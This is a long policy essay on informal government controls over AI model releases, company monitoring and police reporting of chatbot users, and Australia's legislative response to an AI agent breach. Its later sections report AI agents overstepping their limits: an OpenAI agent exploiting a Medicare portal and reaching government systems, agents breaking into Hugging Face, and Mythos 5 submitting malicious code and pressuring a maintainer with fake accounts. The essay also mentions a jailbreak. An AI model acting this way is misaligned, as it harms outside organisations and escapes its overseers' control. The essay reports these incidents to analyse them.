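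The two sides still disagree about what happened in those calls, but whoever is right, the power has a problem because each reason on the list implies a different end date. Controls imposed over a jailbreak would end when the company fixed it, and controls imposed over a lack of trust would end when officials felt reassured. Controls meant to give the government time to prepare might last weeks or years. On 26 June officials let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June they lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government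 standoff*. Nobody outside the talks could tell which condition Anthropic had met, so other developers could not learn from the case how to avoid similar controls.

In the talks, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models, advance copies of its reports on misuse, dedicated staff, and computing power for government testing. Some of this built on nearly two years of earlier cooperation, and the company may have wanted to offer the rest. But a full account of what the government obtained while the controls were in force has to include these promises, though export law requires none of them.

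### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. The administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to spot threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

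Accounts differ on how much control this gave the government. TechSpot, citing The Information, reports that officials would approve customers case by case. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. It called the arrangement a short-term step and objected to making it "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared a wider release in early July after technical testing and talks with executives. OpenAI planned the public launch for 9 July, thirteen days after the preview.

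In this case, about half the parts on the list were missing. The White House held the power, OpenAI was the target and the effect was a delay. Nobody announced a legal basis, a threshold, a penalty or a way to appeal, and the delay was to end whenever officials were satisfied.

### Licensing without a licensing law

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democratic Party, rarely agree about regulation, but both concluded, as Ball had, that the United States had acquired de facto licensing, whether by accident or stealth.

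Cato dislikes formal licensing and thinks informal licensing is worse. Like Ball, it compares the process with that of the Food and Drug Administration, whose powers Congress has defined. Cato argues that, after the Fable episode, nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make the next one safe enough. It fears that an administration could use any available tool to punish a company it disliked.

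In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It worries about one president holding that power in secret. For example, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee, and the public might never find out. The Center does not allege that anybody has done this.

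Both organisations say that the review is voluntary in name only. That can be true even if officials never make a threat. A developer that cares only about money will wait for approval whenever waiting would cost less than the loss from a government shutdown of its model multiplied by the chance that refusing to wait leads to one. For example, with invented figures, if waiting costs $50 million and a shutdown would cost $1 billion, the developer will wait whenever that chance is above 5%. After 12 June, no developer could sensibly put the chance at zero.

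The facts only partly fit this account. Cato expects retaliation against companies that do not submit to testing, yet Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch. Officials said they were angered by how the company responded to a problem found afterwards. That looks more like a power to recall a product than a licensing requirement. The GPT-5.6 request is closer to licensing because it came before the launch and ended with official clearance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited release "bad news". Multiple sources told Fox Business that the government had described Fable as the first test case for the new executive order. If so, officials were treating the voluntary review and the export controls as parts of one system.

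Two cases in one month are a small sample. If a developer started selling a closed frontier model without government review and faced no consequences, that would be good evidence against the description.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review. On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to see the result. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government had no plans to publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

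The public details come from people who attended or heard about the meetings. They told Axios, for its August *Scoop* (2026), that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either phrase. While the government has a model, the framework requires secure storage and detailed logs and limits which employees can access the model. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also report, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, that the framework exempts open models, which anyone can download.

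If these accounts are right, the review has become narrower since June, because it now exempts open models and the order did not. It may also have become wider, because the order's test was about cyber capabilities and "national security risks" could include much more. Function creep is hard to notice even when everybody can read both texts, and here only the companies and the government can compare them.

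It is also unclear who is in charge of AI regulation. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, notes that the White House had not made any one department or official responsible, and that the National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary were leading the work jointly. Five Democratic senators wrote to ask how the government evaluates models and what justified the controls on Anthropic. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the result was a "soft compliance" system, in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk.

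In late September the administration moved back towards self-regulation, at least in public. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which calls for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump described it as "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump still opposed federal legislation. The commitment did not replace the June order or limit the government's use of export controls, so the government still had the informal power that worried Cato and the Center for American Progress.

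### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An earlier conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows what changes when a government puts its power in writing. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its models ran on classified networks. The company would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and did not accept that a supplier should decide which lawful operations it could carry out.

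In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to drop the limits. If it refused, he threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would stop military contractors from using its products in their Pentagon work. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that a product is too dangerous for the armed forces to rely on, while using the Act would imply that they cannot do without it.

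Anthropic refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon went ahead with the designation instead of using the Defense Production Act. The company sued in March. It had to file in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, and challenges to each go to a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the second law while it considered the case. Neither decision was a final ruling.

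In June, Axios still described Anthropic as blacklisted by the Pentagon. Bove saw an "uneasy truce" by July, but in August the Center for American Progress said the administration was still fighting for the designation in federal court. The truce therefore seems to have applied more to the release of models than to the Pentagon's original complaint.

The Pentagon has reason to worry that a supplier could switch off its software over a policy disagreement, but it could have dealt with that by ending the contract and buying from someone else. The designation went further by putting pressure on Anthropic's other customers. Safety-washing is a fair description if the purpose was to punish the company, which a judge found likely. She could reach that view because the government had named a statute, whose conditions she could compare with what officials had done. Nobody outside the government and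 Anthropic could make such a comparison for the June letter.

### Written state laws

California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York followed in December with the RAISE Act. Both require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. California also requires a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model, and protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. 高 reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, hopes matching laws in states such as California, New York and Illinois will become a standard that Congress adopts for the whole country.

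| Part of the power | Review under Order 14409 | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | NSA director classifies models; several agencies share the review | Commerce Department | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | Office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports; attorney general enforces |
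| Trigger | Secret threshold for cyber capability | Reported jailbreak and failed talks | Training a model above a set size, releasing it, or a serious incident | Training a model above a set size, or a serious incident |
| What it can compel | Nothing on paper; asks for up to 30 days' access | Licence before any foreign national has access; penalties | Published safety framework and release reports; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; fines up to $1 million | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours; fines up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
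| Against whom | Developers of closed frontier models that take part | Anthropic, and in effect all its users of these models | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue |
| Legal basis | Presidential order | Unpublished letter, probably under the 2018 export law | Statute | Statute |
| Appeal | None in the order | Private talks; very limited court review | Attorney general must go to court to obtain a fine | Attorney general must go to court to obtain a fine |
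| End | No date; a president can revoke it | No published date; lifted after 18 days | No expiry date; legislature can repeal it | Starts in January 2027; no expiry date; legislature can repeal it |

The state laws are much clearer but allow much less. Neither lets an official stop a model from going on sale. A developer that publishes a poor safety framework, follows it and reports its incidents on time has mostly complied. The strongest power in the table, to take a product away from its users overnight, has the fewest written conditions. Someone who read only the American AI statutes would conclude that the government cannot block a release.

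The state laws are also weak on two parts of the list. They have no expiry date, and California exempts the incident reports it receives from public records requests, which can make it hard to see how officials use their power.

### Why informal powers are harder to control

The public learned about the Fable controls from Anthropic's announcement, and about the GPT-5.6 request from a leak and then a company blog post. Neither company had to disclose anything. A developer that hopes for government contracts, or fears another letter, has a reason to agree quietly to a delay and describe it as a technical matter, so there may be other cases the public doesn't know about. When the government enforces a statute, researchers can at least count the fines and court filings.

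An informal request is also hard to challenge, because a court needs something to review. The US Supreme Court did hold in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. But a plaintiff has to show coercion, which is difficult when the company has called its cooperation voluntary, as OpenAI did.

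Ending an informal power is harder still. A legislature can repeal a statute or let it expire, but officials who ask for favours use a mixture of contracts, export law and personal influence, so there is no single document to cancel. For example, if a later president revoked Order 14409, the Commerce Department could still send another letter.

Flexibility is an advantage, though. The government acted three days after Fable's release, and if the jailbreak had been as serious as officials believed, a procedure that took three months would have been useless. The controls also lasted only eighteen days, whereas the statutory duty to carry an identity card lasted more than twelve years. A regulator with a fixed list of dangerous capabilities might have missed this one, or kept testing for it long after it stopped mattering. Congress has been slow too. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson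 said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of the House's own AI task force, according to Duball.

The eighteen days are weaker evidence than they seem. The controls ended quickly for one of the world's most valuable companies, which could send senior technical staff to Washington and hold daily meetings with officials. A small developer might have waited far longer. Officials also kept their authority when they lifted the controls, so they can impose them again just as fast. Bove counts that possibility among the risks to Anthropic's planned public share sale.

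A statute could let officials decide quickly and still require them to give reasons soon afterwards. Anthropic wants any legal power to block releases to be transparent and to rest on technical facts. The Center for American Progress suggests a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote in Congress to override the president. It would apply those checks "regardless of the authority used", so officials who found the new procedure inconvenient could not avoid them by going back to export controls.

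## Setting out what AI companies monitor and report

AI companies also hold safety powers, and theirs affect ordinary users. OpenAI and Anthropic scan conversations, close accounts and sometimes report users to the police, under terms of service that they can change without a legislature's approval. A user who wants to know what gets someone reported has to piece it together from policies, court filings and news stories.

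### From a message to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's process for violent content, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and do. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged chat and the conversation around it, then dismisses it, acts on it or passes it on.
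3. If the user has committed a serious enough violation, OpenAI closes the account and tries to find the user's other accounts. The user can appeal.
4. If the case shows signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further using "structured criteria", and mental health experts help with difficult cases.
5. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The user need not have mentioned a target, a method or a time.

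Anthropic also combines classifiers with human review, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026). The company says in its policy on government requests that it generally hands over user data only when the law requires it, with an exception for emergencies involving imminent physical harm or death. Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026) reports that since 10 September 2026 Anthropic's broader privacy policy has let it share data when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". A threat to burn down an empty warehouse next month might fall under the privacy policy but not the emergency exception.

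Both companies can often work out who a user is. When Anthropic reports someone, it can give the police the name, email address, phone number and billing address on the account. OpenAI predicts which users are under 18, and in October 2026 it said it was working to give these users less information about weapons, even if their chats showed no violent intent. Parents who link their account to a teenager's cannot read the chats, but OpenAI may alert them if its system and reviewers detect signs of acute distress.

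Retention is the hardest stage to trace. Neither OpenAI's post nor its general page on enforcement, *Transparency & content moderation*, specifies how long the company keeps a chat that a reviewer has read and dismissed. The retention period matters because the standard for reporting can change after a user writes a message. In March 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that OpenAI would go back through previously flagged cases and report any that met its new, looser criteria. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. If Solomon was right, OpenAI could report a conversation to the police that its reviewers had cleared under the old criteria.

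### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI announced its looser criteria while facing criticism for not having alerted the police about a user. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at her former school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Solomon that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had considered whether to tell the police. They did not, because they found no "credible and imminent planning".

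She then opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released her name. The ban had therefore failed to keep her off the service and had removed OpenAI's best way of monitoring her. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the first account under the current criteria.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a US federal court in September over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. The province alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles chats that could lead to violence. Its attorney general also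 complained that the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026).

On 7 December OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss this and related lawsuits. It argued that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that no court has ever applied a duty to warn to an AI company.

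OpenAI has a point about the relationship, because a therapist knows a patient personally and OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. But its staff had read this user's chats and considered making a report, so her case is quite different from that of a user whose chats nobody had read. The 1,800 refusals could also help either side, since they suggest both that the chatbot mostly behaved as intended and that the company had many warnings.

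### Anthropic's reports in San Francisco and Florida

Anthropic has drawn attention for reporting its users. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man said he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him.

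Four days was a long time to wait if Anthropic thought an attack was imminent, and if it didn't, it is unclear which standard the report met. The investigative reporter Daniel Boguslaw writes that Anthropic also declined to show the police the messages, citing internal policy. That protected some of the user's privacy but left officers with little means of judging the accusation.

The Florida case came six weeks later. Early on Saturday 26 September, a 30-year-old woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's system flagged the messages, and a human team reviewed them because of their severity, then told the police. Deputies arrested her at home. On 30 September, prosecutors charged her with a felony under a state law that covers written threats of a mass shooting.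 The sheriff said she had described using AI like a "diary". Anthropic had not commented publicly by early October, so most of what the public knows about its handling of the case comes from the police.

Her messages were more specific than many, and a reviewer who read about a named target and then a new gun had good reason to worry. But the charge concerns the threat, so a court may have to decide whether someone who writes to a chatbot, with no idea that a person might read it, has threatened anybody.

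Police records show that Anthropic went to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026 over threats to its staff or offices, and five of those threats came from Claude conversations or support chats, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). In July a user told Claude that they would bomb the company's headquarters that afternoon. Anthropic's analyst did not consider the threat credible because no attack had occurred, but the company reported it the next day. In June a man in Oklahoma, angry about a refund, wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. A security employee ran a background check, found a history of violence and judged the threat credible, but noted that Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man later agreed that the company "did what it was supposed to do", and he still uses Claude.

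In these cases Anthropic was both the possible victim and the judge of the evidence. This gives the company a reason to use a lower threshold for threats against itself than for threats against strangers, though it does not make the reports wrong. Anthropic told *The Wall Street Journal* that it also follows "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", and Boguslaw argues that its security team is monitoring activists. His evidence includes a job advert that lists activism among the threats to track, and an interview in which staff describe rerouting an executive around a protest. None of his evidence shows that Anthropic searches Claude conversations for critics. A published rule against doing so would put little burden on an honest company.

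### The companies' case for monitoring

People have used chatbots to prepare attacks. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the man behind the Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion in January 2025 asked ChatGPT about explosives and evading the police, and a 16-year-old in Finland spent months refining an attack plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates. AI company staff also face danger. San Francisco police arrested someone in April 2026 for allegedly throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, Reuters reported.

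Training a model to refuse does not remove the need to monitor. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* tested four popular chatbots against the kinds of harm named in a Canadian online-safety bill, C-34. Of 420 attempts to manipulate the chatbots over several messages, 145 ended with a chatbot producing the harmful content in full. Even when a model refuses completely, a would-be attacker can look elsewhere. The company may be the only one that has seen the whole pattern, since a single message often looks harmless and the user may have told nobody else.

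OpenAI also says that most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between the company and the user. It made "over 200" referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, or about one per million users or fewer, given its hundreds of millions of users. The figure suggests that reviewers dismiss cases or ban users far more often than they report them to the police, but it does not show how often those decisions are right.

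### How often a flag would be right

Even a very accurate system makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. In an invented example, a company has one billion users, and one in a million of them is planning violence. Its system flags 90% of those people and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else.

- 1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,000 people planning violence
- 1,000 × 90% = 900 correct flags
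- 999,999,000 × 0.01% = about 100,000 false flags
- 900 ÷ 100,900 = about 0.9% of flags are right

The company would flag roughly 111 harmless people for every person planning violence. Human review can change this enormously, depending on how cautious the reviewers are. The figures in this table are also invented:

| What happens to the flags | People planning violence reported | Harmless people reported | Share of reports that are right |
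|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports every flag | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Reviewers pass on 90% of real cases and 1% of harmless ones | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Reviewers pass on 98% of real cases and 10% of harmless ones | 882 | 10,000 | 8% |

Careful reviewers would miss 90 of the people the system had caught, but would keep 99,000 harmless people from being reported to the police. Nervous reviewers would find 72 more people planning violence than careful ones, but would also report 9,000 more harmless people. Whether that is justified depends partly on what the police do next, since a phone call does much less damage than an armed visit or a felony charge.

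Human review of the flags would not be very expensive. At ten minutes each, 100,900 flags would take about 16,800 hours, or roughly what nine people work in a year. But it would intrude on the privacy of about 100,000 harmless people, because strangers would read their conversations.

Monitoring may change what people write even if they never trigger a flag. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* argues that people who expect surveillance censor themselves and become more conformist, though it discusses AI surveillance in general and does not measure how chatbot users react. Self-censorship could also reduce safety, because someone who fears a police report may avoid mentioning violent thoughts to a chatbot that would have suggested getting help.

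### Why liability for silence leads to more reports

A company that fails to report an attacker may face grieving families, a provincial government and a hostile press, while reporting a harmless person will usually leave it with one upset user. If it considers only the harm to itself, it should report a flagged user when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *k*, where *p* is the chance that the user is a real attacker, *L* is the harm to the company from staying silent about a real attacker, and *k* is the harm to the company from reporting a harmless user.

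Suppose *L* is $10 million and *k* is $1,000. For the average unreviewed flag in the example above, staying silent would have an expected cost of about $89,000, while reporting would cost about $1,000. The company would report every flag without reviewing it. If it also had to pay each harmless person it reported $100,000 for the arrest, legal fees and lost work, reporting would cost about $100,000 per flag, and the company would have a good reason to review first. Liability makes companies consider victims, which is desirable, but little makes them similarly consider the people they wrongly report.

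OpenAI's wording has moved in the direction this predicts. In 2025 the company wrote that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of "serious physical harm to others", Al-Sibai reported in Futurism. By April 2026 OpenAI had replaced "may refer" with "notify" in a new post and dropped the words "serious physical". After the shooting, Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would make changes itself if OpenAI did not make them quickly, according to The Logic. OpenAI then promised the police a direct contact and agreed to keep strengthening its referral criteria.

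Legal pressure cannot explain all of this. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria several months before her letter, which was probably before the shooting. OpenAI also made only two hundred referrals in a quarter, far fewer than the number of flags, so it must see some downside to reporting too many people, perhaps that it would lose trust or that the police would lose patience.

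The lawsuits could lead some companies to monitor less. If a duty to warn begins when staff learn of a threat, a company can avoid the duty by not looking for threats, much as encryption spares a company from answering subpoenas. A statute could prevent this by setting out what a company must do after a threat is flagged. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, warned that only restricting who can use chatbots would leave those obligations undefined.

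Other governments are adding to the pressure. According to *即将上市之际 OpenAI再收传票* (Wang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, alleging that it had hidden serious risks and that criminals had exploited ChatGPT. If the courts dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases, the legal part of *L* will shrink, but the public blame will remain.

### Making the monitoring accountable

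In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Geist (2026) responded to Tumbler Ridge by asking companies to be more open about how they make these decisions. A published threshold would be a good start. OpenAI's post gives users some idea of its standard with the phrase "imminent and credible risk", but it does not list the structured criteria that investigators apply. Canada's AI safety institute gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols in April, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026), so a government body can at least check them. Brinsa found no threshold in Anthropic's policies, which describe what the company may do without specifying who decides or how quickly.

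Companies may object that publishing a detailed threshold would teach dangerous users what to avoid writing. That is a reason to withhold the list of phrases that trigger a flag, but a weaker reason to withhold how likely and how serious a danger must be before staff call the police, or whether they treat threats against the company differently.

Published counts would show how companies apply the threshold. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that OpenAI gave no breakdown of its more than 200 referrals. The company plans regular reports from early 2027, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). To be useful, these reports would have to give the number of chats the system flagged, the number a person read, the number referred to police in each country, and the number of those referrals that police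 found to be harmless. They should also count the attackers whose chats reviewers read but did not report. Without counts of both kinds of error, a rise in referrals could reflect better detection or just more nervousness among reviewers.

OpenAI already publishes more about requests that come from governments. It reports that it received 10 emergency requests for user data in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one of them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 such requests for the first half of 2026. Even allowing for the different periods, the company now seems to start many more emergency disclosures than the police request, leaving aside child-abuse material, which it reports through a separate system. OpenAI decides whether to believe the police when they claim an emergency, but nobody outside the company checks OpenAI's own claims before the data goes out.

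The limit on how long a company keeps flagged chats could depend on the outcome of the review. The company could delete its copy of a chat within weeks if the flag was dismissed, keep a banned user's chats until the time for appeal had passed, and hold referred chats for as long as a court needed them. It could not then re-examine old cases when its criteria changed, and might occasionally miss an attacker as a result. But users would know that a joke from three years ago could not be judged under a rule that did not exist when they made it.

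Notice and appeal exist mainly for bans. OpenAI writes that it "may notify" users of an enforcement action and its reasons, and that it will reverse the action if an appeal succeeds. It does not promise, on either of its pages on monitoring, to tell users that it has reported them to the police. Telling them immediately could be dangerous, but a company could tell them after a fixed delay, which a judge could extend. Restoring an account would not help someone a company had wrongly reported to the police. The company would have to tell the police of its mistake and ask them to correct any record of the report.

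## Testing whether the stated danger supports the power

A power can be clearly written and open to appeal but still be unjustified, because the danger is small or the power does little about it. Courts in many countries use a proportionality test to check for these problems. The UK Supreme Court set out a well-known version in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), after the Treasury had shut an Iranian bank out of Britain's financial markets over Iran's nuclear programme. The judges accepted that the danger was serious, but the bank won because the Treasury could not explain why it had singled out one bank when others posed the same risk.

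The test consists of four questions:

| Question | Evidence it needs | Usual dodge |
|---|---|---|
| Does the measure serve a real aim? | Incidents, test results or a worked-out account of who would be hurt and how | Saying "safety" without naming the harm, or keeping the evidence secret |
| Does it work? | A replay of a past incident with the measure in force | Describing how bad the incident was |
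| Is it the least intrusive measure that would work? | A comparison with alternatives, including ones that burden the government | Comparing the measure only with doing nothing |
| Is it worth its cost to rights? | An estimate of the harm it prevents and of the burden on everyone it affects | Counting the whole danger as the benefit |

The last dodge is to cite the full harm of a breach instead of the expected harm a rule would prevent. If a breach would do $100 million of harm and a rule lowers its yearly chance from 5% to 4%, the rule prevents an expected $1 million of harm a year, but its supporters will tend to talk about the $100 million.

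If the answer to every question is yes, the danger is real and the power fits it. If the danger is real but a narrower measure would deal with it, or the burden outweighs the benefit, the power is too wide. If officials want the power for some other reason, the danger is a pretext, even if it is real. The distinction matters because amendments can fix a power that is too wide, but officials who are using a pretext will resist them. Offering officials a narrower power that still covers the whole danger can help tell the two cases apart, since someone worried about the danger has little reason to refuse it. The Pentagon, by contrast, had the narrower option of ending Anthropic's contract but chose to blacklist the company.

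### The breach in Australia

Australia has no national bill of rights, so its courts may never ask these questions about an AI law. Legislators can still ask them, and the government's current plans are good practice because the danger is well documented and nobody has drafted the bill yet.

Early on 19 June 2026, Canberra time, an internal OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) was researching medical spending at the company's request, without the safeguards of its public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in parliament, the agent failed to get non-public data from one government health body, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an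 account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records or other personal information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the agent reached four government systems in all.

The government learned of this 84 days later. OpenAI did not know either for up to 54 of those days. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company took another 29 days to send an email, which went to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, checked the inbox once a day. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia*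 (2026).

The government commissioned a review from its own agencies, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). Ministers released the 18 recommendations on 10 November but at first withheld the report. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. PM&C has since published the report, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The review found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures, which work well for malicious hacking, were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. The government accepted all the recommendations, which include staff exchanges with AI companies, better cyber defence and new criminal law.

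### How strong the evidence of danger is

OpenAI found the Australian breach only because its agents had also broken into Hugging Face in July. That attack was more alarming because Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other developers download, so an intruder who altered files there could in principle reach many other companies. OpenAI then reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and found the June breach. Within about two months, its unreleased models had broken into a private company and a government, neither of which had asked for a test.

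The problem extended beyond OpenAI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler treats the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute as a legal problem as well as an engineering one, because in each case a system acting under someone's authority harmed or could have harmed an outsider.

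The 8% figure comes from tests in which the institute asked the agents to hack something and turned off safeguards against misuse, so it doesn't measure the rate in ordinary use. That rate could be tiny and still matter. If one run in a hundred million led to a break-in, two billion runs would produce about twenty break-ins.

The known harm has been small, and Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach "minor". The incidents are strong evidence that agents will break into systems nobody told them to enter, but weaker evidence about how much damage the next break-in will do. That is enough to satisfy the first question, because a government does not have to wait for serious harm, such as an agent disabling a hospital, before it asks developers to keep their agents contained.

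### Whether the proposed measures would have prevented it

The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a new AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists six duties under consideration: security controls at every stage of development, management of serious risks, rapid notification of incidents, independent evaluation, published safety frameworks, and keeping up with new standards. The main measures do very different things when replayed against June:

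| Measure | Would it have prevented the breach? | What else it would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing the portal's flaw | Yes | Kept out human hackers too |
| Security controls during development | Probably, if they had restricted the agent's internet access | Protected other targets, including Hugging Face |
| Rapid notification | No | Warned the government about four weeks earlier |
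| Independent evaluation | Only if testers had seen the model before this run | Shown how the model behaves under pressure |
| Published safety frameworks | No | Let outsiders compare promises with conduct |
| Regulator with penalties | Only by getting companies to obey the other duties | Investigated afterwards |
| "Failure to prevent" offence | Uncertain | Punished a careless developer |

The stated danger best supports a power to require security controls during development. The agent did its damage inside OpenAI's training and evaluation work, so a law that applied only at release would have missed it. Such a law would also have missed the Hugging Face attack. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists controls on internal deployment and training among the powers that the UK lacks. Requiring security controls is also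 fairly unintrusive, because it governs what a developer's machines can reach and does not require anybody to read users' conversations.

A reporting duty also fits the danger because the flaw stayed open for almost three months, and anyone else could have used it in that time. With a 72-hour deadline running from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to notify the government by 15 August, 26 days before it did. No deadline could have shortened the 54 days in which the company didn't know. The PM&C review proposed that the government consider mandatory reporting with time limits and explore legal protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. The protections could matter as much as the deadline, since a company that expects prosecution has a reason not to look through its old logs.

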